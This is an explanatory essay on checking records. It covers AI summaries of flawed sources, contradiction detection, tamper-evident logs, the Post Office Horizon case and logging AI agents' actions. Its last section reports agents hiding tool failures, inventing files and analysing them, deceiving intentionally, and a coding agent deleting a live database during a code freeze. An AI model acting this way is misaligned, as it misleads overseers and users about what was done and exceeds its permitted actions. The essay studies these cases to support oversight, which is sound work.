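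People have often welcomed summaries that add to or correct their sources. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, describes an early finding that more than half of the unsupported names and other specifics in models' summaries were true, and suggests that such additions can provide useful background. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists wanted summaries not to repeat wrong information from a source. That preference makes sense for a doctor who needs the right dose, but a regulator investigating how a wrong dose got into the record needs to see the error.

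### Why a faithful summary can be false

Researchers usually judge summaries by their *faithfulness*, which *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines as staying consistent with the source. *Factuality* means agreement with the facts. The two can conflict. Under the rules of *FaithBench* (2024), a test of AI summaries, a summary that calls water odorless contains a hallucination if the source passage says water has a smell.

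Kochelka and colleagues gave their judge model another example, in which the input stated that the northernmost national park in the Czech Republic was named "the main railway station building in Prague." In the example, a sentence repeating this deserved full marks because it matched the input.

The four ways of handling the forged valve test show what such a score would reward.

| Line in the summary | Does it match report 137? | Is it true? |
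|---|---|---|
| Pass-through: "the last on 28 June" | Yes | No |
| Silent correction: "on 8 July, eight days late" | No | Yes |
| Omission: "in working order" | Yes, in that it contradicts nothing there | Yes, as far as it goes |
| Flag: "28 June, a Sunday. Neighboring reports suggest 8 July" | Mostly, though a strict scorer might call the doubt an unsupported addition | Yes |

A faithfulness score measures how closely a summary matches its source, so when the source contains a forged date, a summary that repeats the date gets full credit and one that gives the true date is marked wrong. The score is still useful because regulators do not want a model that invents things, but an agency that chose its summarizer by this score alone would pick the one that most reliably repeats forgeries.

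Some tests do give models credit for flagging problems. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the 2024 benchmark FaithEval has 4,992 questions about passages. Some questions come with documents that contradict each other, and the correct response is to report the conflict. Others come with a passage that contradicts common knowledge, such as one stating that wood is magnetic, and the correct response is to answer according to the passage. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often reverted to common knowledge on the second type. By these rules, a model should flag report 137 if another report contradicts its date, but should repeat the date if only the calendar contradicts it.

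Models that grade summaries have the same trouble with false sources. Sun and colleagues describe a passage on toothache that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. A model repeated the advice accurately, as its task required, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer incorrect because the advice was harmful. On 50 such answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. A low faithfulness score may therefore mean only that the judge disagreed with the source.

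### Omission and smoothing

Models may omit content more often than they invent it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences to evaluate AI-written medical notes. The rate of invented content was 1.47 percent, and the rate of omission was 3.45 percent.

Omissions are also harder for an automated checker to catch, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) indicates. Under one set of instructions in that paper, the judge reviews items in a medical note that are worded differently from the doctor-patient conversation, so it never considers anything missing from the note. Similarly, a checker that looks up each statement in the one-page plant summary will never open report 137 if the summary does not mention it.

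Models lose caveats especially easily. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* lists details that a model can drop when summarizing a medical record, such as how acute a condition was, when it occurred and how sure the doctor was. The most detailed measurements of this problem concern scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the originals, such as a claim about patients in general where the original reported a result only for the patients in one trial.

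One paper reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary described it as "a safe and effective treatment option" for them. A summary of an inspection report could easily overgeneralize in the same way. "The inspector found no leaks in the six valves tested" might become "the valves do not leak," and the regulator would not know that some valves had not been tested.

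Across three models that summarized full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those in expert summaries of the same articles. The standard was strict, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as broadening. The same standard applied to the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the articles.

Most of the models drew broad conclusions more often when asked to be accurate. With a plain request, DeepSeek's summaries contained broad conclusions in 26 more cases per 100 than the abstracts did. With an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, the difference rose to 67. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 11 to 4. Reducing the randomness of the models' output helped considerably. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are out of date, but the result is a good reason to test an instruction before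 relying on it. Newer models still make similar mistakes. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a summary by Google's Gemini reported that a bias inflated scores for informativeness and faithfulness, when the source had found the effect in scores for coherence and conciseness.

These losses can add up when models rewrite each other's output. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate 150 English documents from each of three collections into another language and back, up to 100 times. Translating through French preserved facts much better than translating through Thai. Tighter instructions and less randomness slowed the loss but did not stop it.

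One text began as a story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. No reporting chain has a hundred stages, but the story had changed by the second round, when the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. A reader would have no reason to doubt that version.

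Repeated rewriting can also preserve a falsehood while making it sound more cautious. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four recent models write short articles from a mixture of true and false accounts of twelve facts. One version of the experiment added the models' own articles to the mixture for the next round, while the other used original material in their place. By the fifth round, the share of articles containing the complete false claim was 7.29 percentage points higher in the recycled version, but the share explicitly endorsing it was 8.33 points lower.

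The softer wording might look like a warning to an overseer, but "some reports place the test on 28 June" does not explain what is wrong with the date or where to look. Liu also tried removing the false details from the recycled articles while the original false accounts stayed in the mixture. In most cases, the next articles repeated the falsehood about as often as before. This suggests that cleaning up the intermediate summaries in a reporting chain will not help much while the false record still feeds into it. The effects varied between models and between the twelve facts, so the size of the averages deserves less weight than their direction.

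### Reading everything

All of this might suggest that overseers should keep AI away from their records. But the alternative is usually an official who reads a few of the reports, and a model can read every one. Suppose the official picks 20 of the 200 plant reports at random and never misses an error in a report they open. The chance of catching the forged date is then

20 ÷ 200 = 10 percent.

A model that reads all 200 does better if its chance of catching such an error exceeds 10 percent. Real officials also miss errors. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research showing that people struggle to spot contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart in a long document.

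Models can search far more text for contradictions than any team of readers could. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents CLAIRE, a system that looks for conflicting facts across Wikipedia and shows them to people with the context needed to judge them. An overseer could use the same approach on an archive of inspection reports, with the model finding conflicts and a person deciding what they mean.

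Models have also improved rapidly at recognizing contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about where fictional places lay in relation to each other. The models could either work out a relation or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o recognized the contradiction 15 percent of the time, while o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, did so 99 percent of the time. Both are old models now. The puzzles were short and artificial, but the results suggest that a modern model can recognize a contradiction when the conflicting statements are side by side.

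Long documents have proved harder. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and left the evidence against each error elsewhere in the paper. An abstract might give a speed-up of 2.5 times, for example, when the results gave 2.25. Two open-weight models found 12.1 percent of the errors when given an ordinary request to review the papers, and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check numbers and claims.

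Even these poor results are better than those of the official who reads 20 reports. To match the higher rate, the official would have to read about 45 of the 200 and miss nothing. The models were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and adding the instruction took almost no effort. Alharbi did not test summaries, but a request for a summary invites even less criticism than a request for a review, so a summarizer would probably report even fewer errors. It makes sense to ask a model to look for problems in a separate step before asking it for a summary.

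A model misses some types of forgery more than others. Under the ordinary request, neither of Alharbi's models found any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. One found 36 percent of the altered numbers when it had only the text, and the other found 1 percent. An official who picks reports at random has some chance of opening a forgery of any type, but a model may miss every forgery of one type, however many records it reads. A forger who can use the same model could find out which type it misses.

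Models can also give false reassurance. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data taken from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model confirmed nine out of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers to support them. A regulator who saw those page numbers would probably assume the model had looked up each entry.

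Telling a model how many errors a text contains can improve its count without helping it find them. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared models' results with and without that number. Given the true number, GPT-5.4 raised its score for counting the errors from 0.58 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but its score for locating them stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved at locating errors, from 0.28 to 0.51. An overseer who asks for "the five errors in these reports" may well receive five, so it is safer to leave out the number and ask where each error is.

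*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) offers a useful standard for flagging false source material, called *premise critique*. The output must identify a specific flaw in the input and explain it clearly. A general warning that "some dates may need checking" would not meet this standard. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5.5 on flawed requests for recommendations, scores how well a response deals with a flaw separately from whether it detects one. This separation matters because, in Kochelka's results, models labeled many inputs false and then wrote them out as fact.

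Some benchmarks make models look worse than they are. *FLAWS* (2025) plants errors in scientific papers and uses a model to filter out those that would be too easy to find. Some real forgers are less careful, such as the one at the chemical plant, who chose a date that fell on a Sunday.

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 147 errors that publishers later corrected. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right, was 10.6 percent for identifying the wrong sentence and 16.9 percent for identifying the wrong words. On artificial errors, the best score for identifying the wrong words was 52 percent. Models did well on artificial errors in digits and units, which is encouraging for anyone looking for altered figures.

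Part of that gap is unrelated to the models' ability, because many published errors contradict nothing else in the article and a reader needs outside knowledge to catch them. The same was true of the Menu reports. A model with all the routine files and a clear instruction to look for contradictions would probably have found nothing, because those files did not contain the true coordinates.

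## Tamper-evident logs and what they can prove

A model that searches records for contradictions can check only the versions it receives. If the forger at the chemical plant had moved the valve test in report 137 to a working day and altered the neighboring reports to match, the text would have contained no sign of the forgery. To catch a forger that careful, the regulator needs a tamper-evident log, which lets someone outside the plant detect changes and deletions but cannot prevent them.

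*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove a page or insert one later. A digital file has no binding, and a person can change it without leaving a mark on the disk. The paper and the work that followed it use mathematics to make such changes detectable.

### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. A hash is quick to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different files that share one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes.

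A regulator who received the hash of report 137 on 8 July could later hash the plant's copy and compare the two hashes. If they differ, the file has changed. The plant would not have to hand over the report on 8 July, which matters when records are confidential. Haber and Stornetta had their users submit hashes for the same reason, and because hashes are small.

A *digital signature* ties a file to a person's key. Only the signer's private key, which stays secret, can produce the signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed. If the inspector signs report 137, the plant cannot alter the date and still show a valid signature unless it has the inspector's private key.

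Signing each report separately leaves two gaps. The inspector could sign a new version and put an old date on it, and the plant could throw away a signed report without affecting the other 199. Closing these gaps requires linking the reports to one another.

### From a chain to a tree

The simplest way to do so is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Take four reports, with H standing for the hash function:

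link 135 = H(report 135)

link 136 = H(link 135, report 136)

link 137 = H(link 136, report 137)

link 138 = H(link 137, report 138)

The last link depends on all four reports and on their order. If someone changes the date in report 137, links 137 and 138 no longer match. But whoever runs the log can recompute both links so that the whole chain matches again. The regulator will notice only if someone outside the plant kept a copy of the old link 138. Every tamper-evident log depends on an outside copy like this.

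Haber and Stornetta built their time-stamping service on such a chain. The service numbers each request and signs a certificate containing the time, the customer's identity, the document's hash and details of the previous certificate. It later gives the customer the identity of whoever made the next request. Anyone who doubts a time-stamp can ask that next customer for their certificate, which should contain the disputed hash, and can then ask the customer after that.

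Long chains are slow to check because an auditor has to work through the entries one by one. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), estimated that proving the presence of one event in a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data. Their design needed 3 kilobytes. It uses a *Merkle tree*, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until a single *root* hash remains.

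The table shows a tree for the same four reports. The codes are invented and much shorter than real hashes.

| Hash | What goes into it | When sealed on 8 July | After someone changes report 137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report 135 | 5e1c | 5e1c |
| B | Report 136 | 90fa | 90fa |
| C | Report 137 | 3b77 | **e204** |
| D | Report 138 | c81d | c81d |
| AB | A and B | 47a9 | 47a9 |
| CD | C and D | f036 | **18be** |
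| Root | AB and CD | 6dd2 | **b95f** |

The hashes C, CD and the root do not match. A regulator who kept only the root would know that something had changed, but not what. A regulator who kept all seven hashes could follow the mismatches down the tree to report 137.

### Proving that a record is there

A regulator who holds the root and a copy of report 137 can check that the report belongs to the log without seeing the other three reports. The plant sends two hashes, D and AB. The regulator hashes the report to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result is 6dd2, this exact report was in the log when the plant sealed it. The altered report would give b95f. The plant cannot make the altered report produce 6dd2 by sending a false D or AB, because finding a value that works would mean breaking the hash function.

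This is an *inclusion proof*. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the inspector adds reports 139 to 141. The new root is the result of hashing the old root together with a single hash that covers the three new reports. The plant sends that hash, and the regulator hashes it together with the old root, 6dd2. If the result equals the new root, the first four reports are still in the log, unaltered and in the same order.

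This proof is short because four reports happen to fill a complete tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an example in which the proof for a log that grows from three records to seven needs four hashes. The number still grows slowly, to at most 21 for a million records.

An auditor needs both inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. If the auditor checks only inclusion proofs, a dishonest operator could build a new tree every week, each internally valid but with a different history.

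The best-known use of these methods is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates used to verify the identity of websites. An authority that issues a certificate to the wrong person could help that person impersonate a bank. In *Certificate Transparency*, the internet specification RFC 6962, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) described public logs in which the bank could look for certificates it had not requested. RFC 9162, which replaced that specification in 2021, notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for inspection reports, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009.

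### Intruders, missing endings and stolen keys

Someone who breaks into a computer has most reason to delete the latest log entries, which may record the break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), Ma and Tsudik call this a *truncation attack*. Sequence numbers reveal an entry missing from the middle, because the numbers skip from 136 to 138, but they don't reveal entries missing from the end, because a log cut off after 136 looks the same as one still waiting for its next entry.

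Someone outside therefore has to know how far the log had got. The machine can frequently send out its latest entry number and root, or write an entry on a fixed schedule even when nothing has happened, so that a missing entry is suspicious. Ma and Tsudik objected that most systems record events as they occur, and that a fixed schedule would waste capacity. The objection carries less weight for an inspectorate that files a few reports a day, because a daily line reading "no inspections" would use little capacity.

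Their own remedy is a single running signature for the whole log. The machine combines the signature on each new entry with the running signature, then erases the separate one. An intruder who finds only the running signature cannot remove the last few entries' signatures from it, so a log with those entries cut off fails the check.

A stolen key is more dangerous, because the thief can sign false entries. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), limited the damage by changing the key after every entry. The machine uses its current secret key to compute an authentication code for the entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and destroys the old one:

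next key = H(current key).

Each day's key is a hash of the previous day's key, and hashes are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A thief who takes Thursday's key can compute Friday's but cannot recover Wednesday's, so he cannot forge Wednesday's entries. A trusted computer elsewhere holds the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every entry.

Nothing protects the entries that the machine writes after the thief takes control. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this and advise sending entries to safety about as often as one expects a break-in. Ma and Tsudik found a further weakness in the original scheme, which lets a reader ask the trusted computer to check only the final entry's code. A thief who has the current key can rewrite entries made since the last upload and still pass that check. The trusted computer detects the change only when it receives the log and verifies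 every code.

### When the owner rewrites the log

These defenses assume an honest owner guarding the log against intruders, but an overseer may have to worry about the owner. The chemical plant has its own keys and computer, so it could change report 137, rebuild the tree and sign the new root without breaking in.

Crosby and Wallach designed their system for an untrusted operator. People who submit entries pass each new signed root directly to outside auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. If the plant rewrites report 137 in August, it cannot produce a consistency proof from July's root to August's. Somebody must ask for that proof to expose the change, so an operator that knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it without being caught.

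An outside *witness* only has to keep a dated copy of the root, and can do so without seeing or understanding the records. Publishing the root also works. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the general principle that proving a document existed before a certain time requires using it to cause an event that other people can observe. A regulator could post every plant's root on its website each evening, and each 32-byte root would make later changes to that plant's reports for the day detectable.

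Publication also protects against the one attack that Haber and Stornetta thought could defeat their linked certificates, in which a dishonest service prepares a false chain long enough to exhaust even the most suspicious challenger. A false chain of any length fails if it has to pass through a root already in print.

Another of their schemes stops the forger from choosing friendly witnesses. The document's own hash selects, in effect at random, the people who must sign it. If a fraction *p* of all possible witnesses would collude and each document needs *k* signatures, the forger should expect to try

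(1/*p*)ᵏ

versions before finding one whose witnesses are all corrupt. With half of them corrupt and 40 signatures, that is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion versions. With nine in ten corrupt, about 263 signatures give the same protection. The successful version would also have to read like a plausible inspection report.

Organizations can also witness one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey had separate machines exchange their latest hashes and enter them in each other's logs. If plants did the same, a plant that wanted to alter its July records undetected would need every plant it had exchanged hashes with to alter its records too.

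### Two logs for two readers

An operator can also keep two logs and show one to the inspector and the other to the regulator. Each log can pass every inclusion and consistency proof because each has its own unbroken history. The Cambodia bombing likewise had two sets of reports for two audiences, and neither audience could have discovered the other set by checking its own reports.

The two readers can expose the trick by comparing roots. If the operator has signed different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures are proof of misconduct that anyone can verify. But the comparison is hard to arrange. The 2013 specification said that Merkle trees avoided the need to trust logs blindly, since comparing roots would reveal a split. The 2021 version instead tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party, because it does not define a way for them to share what they have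 seen.

*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) proposed a *gossip protocol*, in which readers pass on the roots they have received so that someone eventually sees any conflicting versions. This is hard with web browsers because there are so many of them and sharing roots can reveal which sites a person visits. A regulator with a few hundred plants has an easier task. If there is only one official page of roots, the inspector can look up the day's root there and check that report 137 leads to it.

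### Entries nobody made

A proof about a log's contents can't reveal an event that nobody entered. Certificate Transparency deals with this by making submission to a log a condition of using a certificate. The submitter gets a signed receipt that commits the log's operator to including the certificate within a fixed time, and browsers are meant to reject certificates without a receipt. If the certificate never appears in the log, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke that commitment.

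A regulator could adopt the same rule and refuse to count a valve test unless the plant can show a receipt for it. The rule gives the plant a reason to log the tests it carried out, but gives nobody a reason to log a leak. To find unwelcome events that were left out, the regulator needs a separate record of what the log should contain, such as a list of the tests due that month, and has to ask about every item without an entry.

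A delay between filing a report and sealing it creates a smaller risk. If the inspector files report 137 in the morning and the plant computes the root in the evening, anyone who changes the report at lunchtime leaves no trace. In Certificate Transparency, a bad certificate can stay out of public view for up to twice the promised publication delay. Sealing each report on the inspector's device as soon as it is filed would remove most of this risk.

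### The Horizon system

The British Post Office trusted a computer system's records over the word of the people who used it. From about 2000, its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system operated by Fujitsu. Contractors called subpostmasters ran the branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and if a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible.

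About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, which summarizes the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, on human impact and redress. The public inquiry's chairman found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. The inquiry also concluded in that volume that Post Office managers should have known the Horizon system was faulty.

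*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) sets out the technical evidence in a High Court case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. The Post Office argued that its Horizon system was robust and extremely unlikely to have caused the shortfalls in branch accounts, which it blamed on carelessness, error or crime by the subpostmasters. The claimants' expert saw evidence that 22 separate bugs had lasting effects on those accounts.

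Fujitsu's support staff also had far more power over the data than they should have. The original design let them read the branch database and gave them a much stronger permission only temporarily, for authorized emergency changes, but all of them had the stronger permission until 2012. The experts on both sides agreed that anyone with that permission could do whatever they wanted in the system. According to an internal Fujitsu note from 2011, it was a security breach if anyone could write to the branch database without an audit record. The same file recorded that the customer, which Fraser took to be the Post Office, was unaware of the problem.

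A tamper-evident log would have helped with this part of the problem, provided that Fujitsu could not sign on a branch's behalf. Suppose each branch had signed its own transactions and printed the log's root at closing each night. A transaction that Fujitsu inserted later would have lacked the branch's signature, and a change to an earlier transaction would have produced a root that did not match the printout. The subpostmaster could have used that printout as evidence in court. If Fujitsu had held the branch's signing key, the log would have been false evidence that the subpostmaster entered the inserted transaction.

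The log would have helped much less with the bugs. In June 2017, a clerk tried to add £100 to a customer's account for a postal service called Drop and Go. The request timed out and Horizon displayed a message that the top-up had failed, then another five seconds later that it had succeeded. The clerk took the customer's £100, found that the money had not arrived and repeated the transaction. Horizon charged the branch £200. That charge was already false when Horizon recorded it, so sealing the record would have proved only that nobody had changed it since.

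In its note on the incident, Fujitsu suggested that the cause might be "user error." Fraser examined the sequence of messages, including the time-outs and contradictory results, and found no basis for that. So the evidence that cleared the clerk was in Horizon's own records, in a more detailed log than the account that showed the £200. A sealed log of those messages would have been valuable to a subpostmaster who could obtain it. Access was also disputed, and one of the lesser questions at the trial was whether Fujitsu's charges for audit data had discouraged the Post Office from requesting it.

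### A false report, perfectly sealed

Suppose the Air Force had kept a tamper-evident log in 1969. After a raid on Cambodia, a radar controller signs a strike report that gives the coordinates of the cover target in South Vietnam. The log seals the report within a minute, and an outside witness keeps the log's root hash. Four years later, a Senate investigator checks the report. The signature is valid, an inclusion proof shows that the report was in the log when the witness received the root hash, and a consistency proof shows that the entries logged by then haven't changed since. The report passes all three checks even though its coordinates were false when the controller signed it.

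The log might even have strengthened the deception. In March 1973 the Pentagon could have offered the Senate mathematical proof that nobody had altered its records, and a senator could easily have taken that as proof that they were accurate. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user can put garbage into their log. They guarantee only that nobody can secretly change or hide it afterwards.

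Even so, that guarantee is useful against a liar. It establishes which key signed the statement, the latest time it could have been written, and its exact words. Once the secret reports came to light, an investigator could have compared a sealed routine report with the secret one for the same mission and shown that they gave different targets. Nobody could have replaced the routine report with a vaguer version or blamed its coordinates on a later copying error.

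Sealing can also reveal that records were destroyed. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could list the hash of every document it creates in a day and time-stamp the list. If the radar site had done this with its calculations before each raid, burning them would have left hashes with no matching documents. The planners could have avoided that by keeping the calculations off the list, but they would have had to think of it in advance.

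How well sealing records protects them depends on how far ahead a falsifier plans. Haber and Stornetta call a document *tamper-unpredictable* if nobody had the knowledge or the motive to falsify it until long after its creation. A company that seals all its papers every day cannot later secretly alter the few that turn out to be incriminating. Sealing therefore works well against a cover-up improvised after something has gone wrong, as at the chemical plant. It would not have stopped the planners of the Cambodia raids, who had prepared the false account before the bombers took off.

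A sealed log also makes lying riskier over time, because the author cannot revise a false statement as evidence that may contradict it accumulates. The Chicago nursing home investigator could not have removed the impossible meeting with a departed employee from such a log, even after noticing the mistake the next day.

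## Recording what AI agents do

A sealed log preserves whatever its author wrote, so an overseer also needs to know who wrote it. An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task by running commands, opening files and calling other software, often over hundreds of steps. It usually finishes with a short report to the person who assigned the task, who may read nothing else. The report is a poor source record because agents often leave out what went wrong.

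### What agents leave out of their reports

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents built on 11 models. Each of the 200 tasks contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The researchers counted a case as *upward deception* when an agent's final report made the task look more successful than the full record of its steps did.

| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average rate |
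|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file do not work | The agent answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | The agent answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The agent cannot open the right file, but a similar one is in the same folder | The agent uses the similar file without reporting the switch | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | The agent does not report the failed download | 72.0% |
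| | The agent invents the file | 22.3% |
| The file to download does not exist | The agent does not report the failed download | 60.7% |
| | The agent invents the file | 45.0% |

The researchers counted invented files leniently, classing an agent as honest if the file or the agent's answer contained any hint that the contents were synthetic. Some agents invented whole documents, such as medical records, saved them under the requested names and then analyzed them. A reader who checked the agent's report against one of these files would have found that the two agreed, because the agent had written both.

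All 11 models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the behavior persists. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

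An agent can also misreport its work without intending to deceive. Guo and colleagues define misreporting as a mismatch between the report and what happened, regardless of intent. They suggest that it happens because training favors answers that look helpful and complete, and because a failed tool often produces only a line of text, which the agent may treat as a minor glitch.

An agent's final report alone rarely shows whether a false statement was an honest mistake, but its tool results can help. In one task, the agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto and found none, then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. The failed search was already in its context when it wrote the answer, so it had not misread the source.

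A model's written reasoning can be further evidence. Halstead and Westover note that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done something beyond its abilities, the cause might be a hallucination, a bias toward pleasing the user or deliberate deception. When they gave certain difficult requests to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, its reasoning often showed that the deception was intentional. Because the model also wrote the reasoning, it is evidence of intent but not proof.

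The wording of a task affects how often agents hide failures. Guo and colleagues retested three models without the required answer formats, such as multiple choice, and one DeepSeek model's rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent. In the tasks where the team tried an explicit instruction to avoid guessing and report problems, that model's rate fell from 63.8 to 25.0 percent and Kimi K2's fell from 83.3 to 50.0 percent. An agency whose report form has no space for "could not open the file" may therefore encourage false reports.

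Training can also help, but unevenly. OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to deceive less, and the model reported the problem every time the file to download did not exist. When the file existed but GPT-5 had no tool for downloading it, it left out the failure in 72.5 percent of cases.

### Who keeps the record

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses the case to show that, after such an incident, investigators need to establish which command ran, which safety check examined it and whether a person approved it. They cannot check any of these if the only record is the agent's own account.

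Four parties or components could keep the record instead, or alongside one another.

| Recorder | What it can capture | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its plan and its account of each step | Anything it omits or gets wrong | The agent |
| The software that runs the agent | Instructions, the text sent to the model, tool calls and results | Actions that bypass the software | The operator, or anyone who takes over the machine |
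| The tools and services it calls | The requests that arrived and the replies | The agent's instructions and its actions elsewhere | Whoever runs the service |
| Secure hardware | Which code is running and whether anyone has modified it | Whether the inputs and outputs are true | Someone who obtains the hardware's signing key |

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, is a convenient place to record what the agent does because its instructions and tool calls pass through it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a harness that logs the complete text sent to the model before each call, every tool call and every change to the agent's files. The agent cannot access the logging component. A researcher can use the log to see what the agent was given at each step instead of inferring it from the final answer.

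*AgentSight* (2025) places the recorder in the operating system, where it can observe both network traffic and the commands that reach the machine. A recorder there might catch a command that the harness failed to log. It would be harder to establish why the agent ran the command, so *AgentSight* combines observations of the commands and the network traffic.

Neither recorder can log an action that never reaches it. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of recorded events but explicitly do not guarantee that every event is recorded. An overseer who finds no entry for an action still has to ask whether the agent could have acted by another route.

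*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request issue a receipt for it. If a regulator's agent asks the chemical plant's server for report 137, the server's receipt would be evidence of the request even if the agent's own log left it out. Receipts are most useful when the service has no stake in the outcome, but here the plant runs the server and may have an interest in what the receipt contains.

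Secure hardware can help establish that the recorder itself is genuine. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it supports *remote attestation*, in which someone elsewhere gets cryptographic proof that the machine is running specific, unmodified code.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) tested this with a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's output. The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation and the reply shown to the user, and verification detected all three changes.

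If the code that routes an agent's actions to the recorder ran in such an environment, a regulator could check that the recorder was switched on instead of taking the operator's word for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and warn that a stolen signing key could still defeat it. Adapting the hardware to agents is a significant engineering challenge, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), partly because the models need so much memory. Even a perfect attestation would not guarantee that the agent's report is true, because an agent running unmodified software can still invent a file.

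### What an entry should contain

Suppose the regulator's agent has to check that all 200 of the plant's safety reports carry the inspector's signature. One entry in its log might look like this.

| Field | Entry 412 |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 January, 09:31:07 |
| Agent and model | Records agent 2.3; the model requested and the model the provider reported |
| Instruction | Check that all 200 reports carry the inspector's signature |
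| Authorizing person | The regulator's case officer |
| Proposed action | Open report 137 |
| Rule applied | The agent may read reports but not change them: allowed |
| Action carried out | Request to the records server for report 137 |
| Returned result | Error: no response from the server |
| Link to previous entry | Hash of entry 411 |

The agent then writes in its summary, "All 200 reports carry the inspector's signature." Entry 412 shows that the agent failed to read report 137 on this attempt. If no later entry shows a successful attempt, the claim is unsupported. An accurate version would be "199 reports carry the signature, and report 137 did not open."

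Without the returned result, the same entry would falsely support the summary, because a reader who saw a request for report 137 at 09:31 would naturally assume that the agent had read the report. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish recording that an action happened from recording enough to reconstruct it, so a log can list every action and still lack the detail needed to reconstruct them.

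They also prove a result about missing fields. An auditor who checks a log against a rule can conclude that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. If the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the auditor can only reach the third conclusion, however many entries there are. For example, a log without returned results cannot show whether an agent followed the rule "count a report as checked only if the server returned it."

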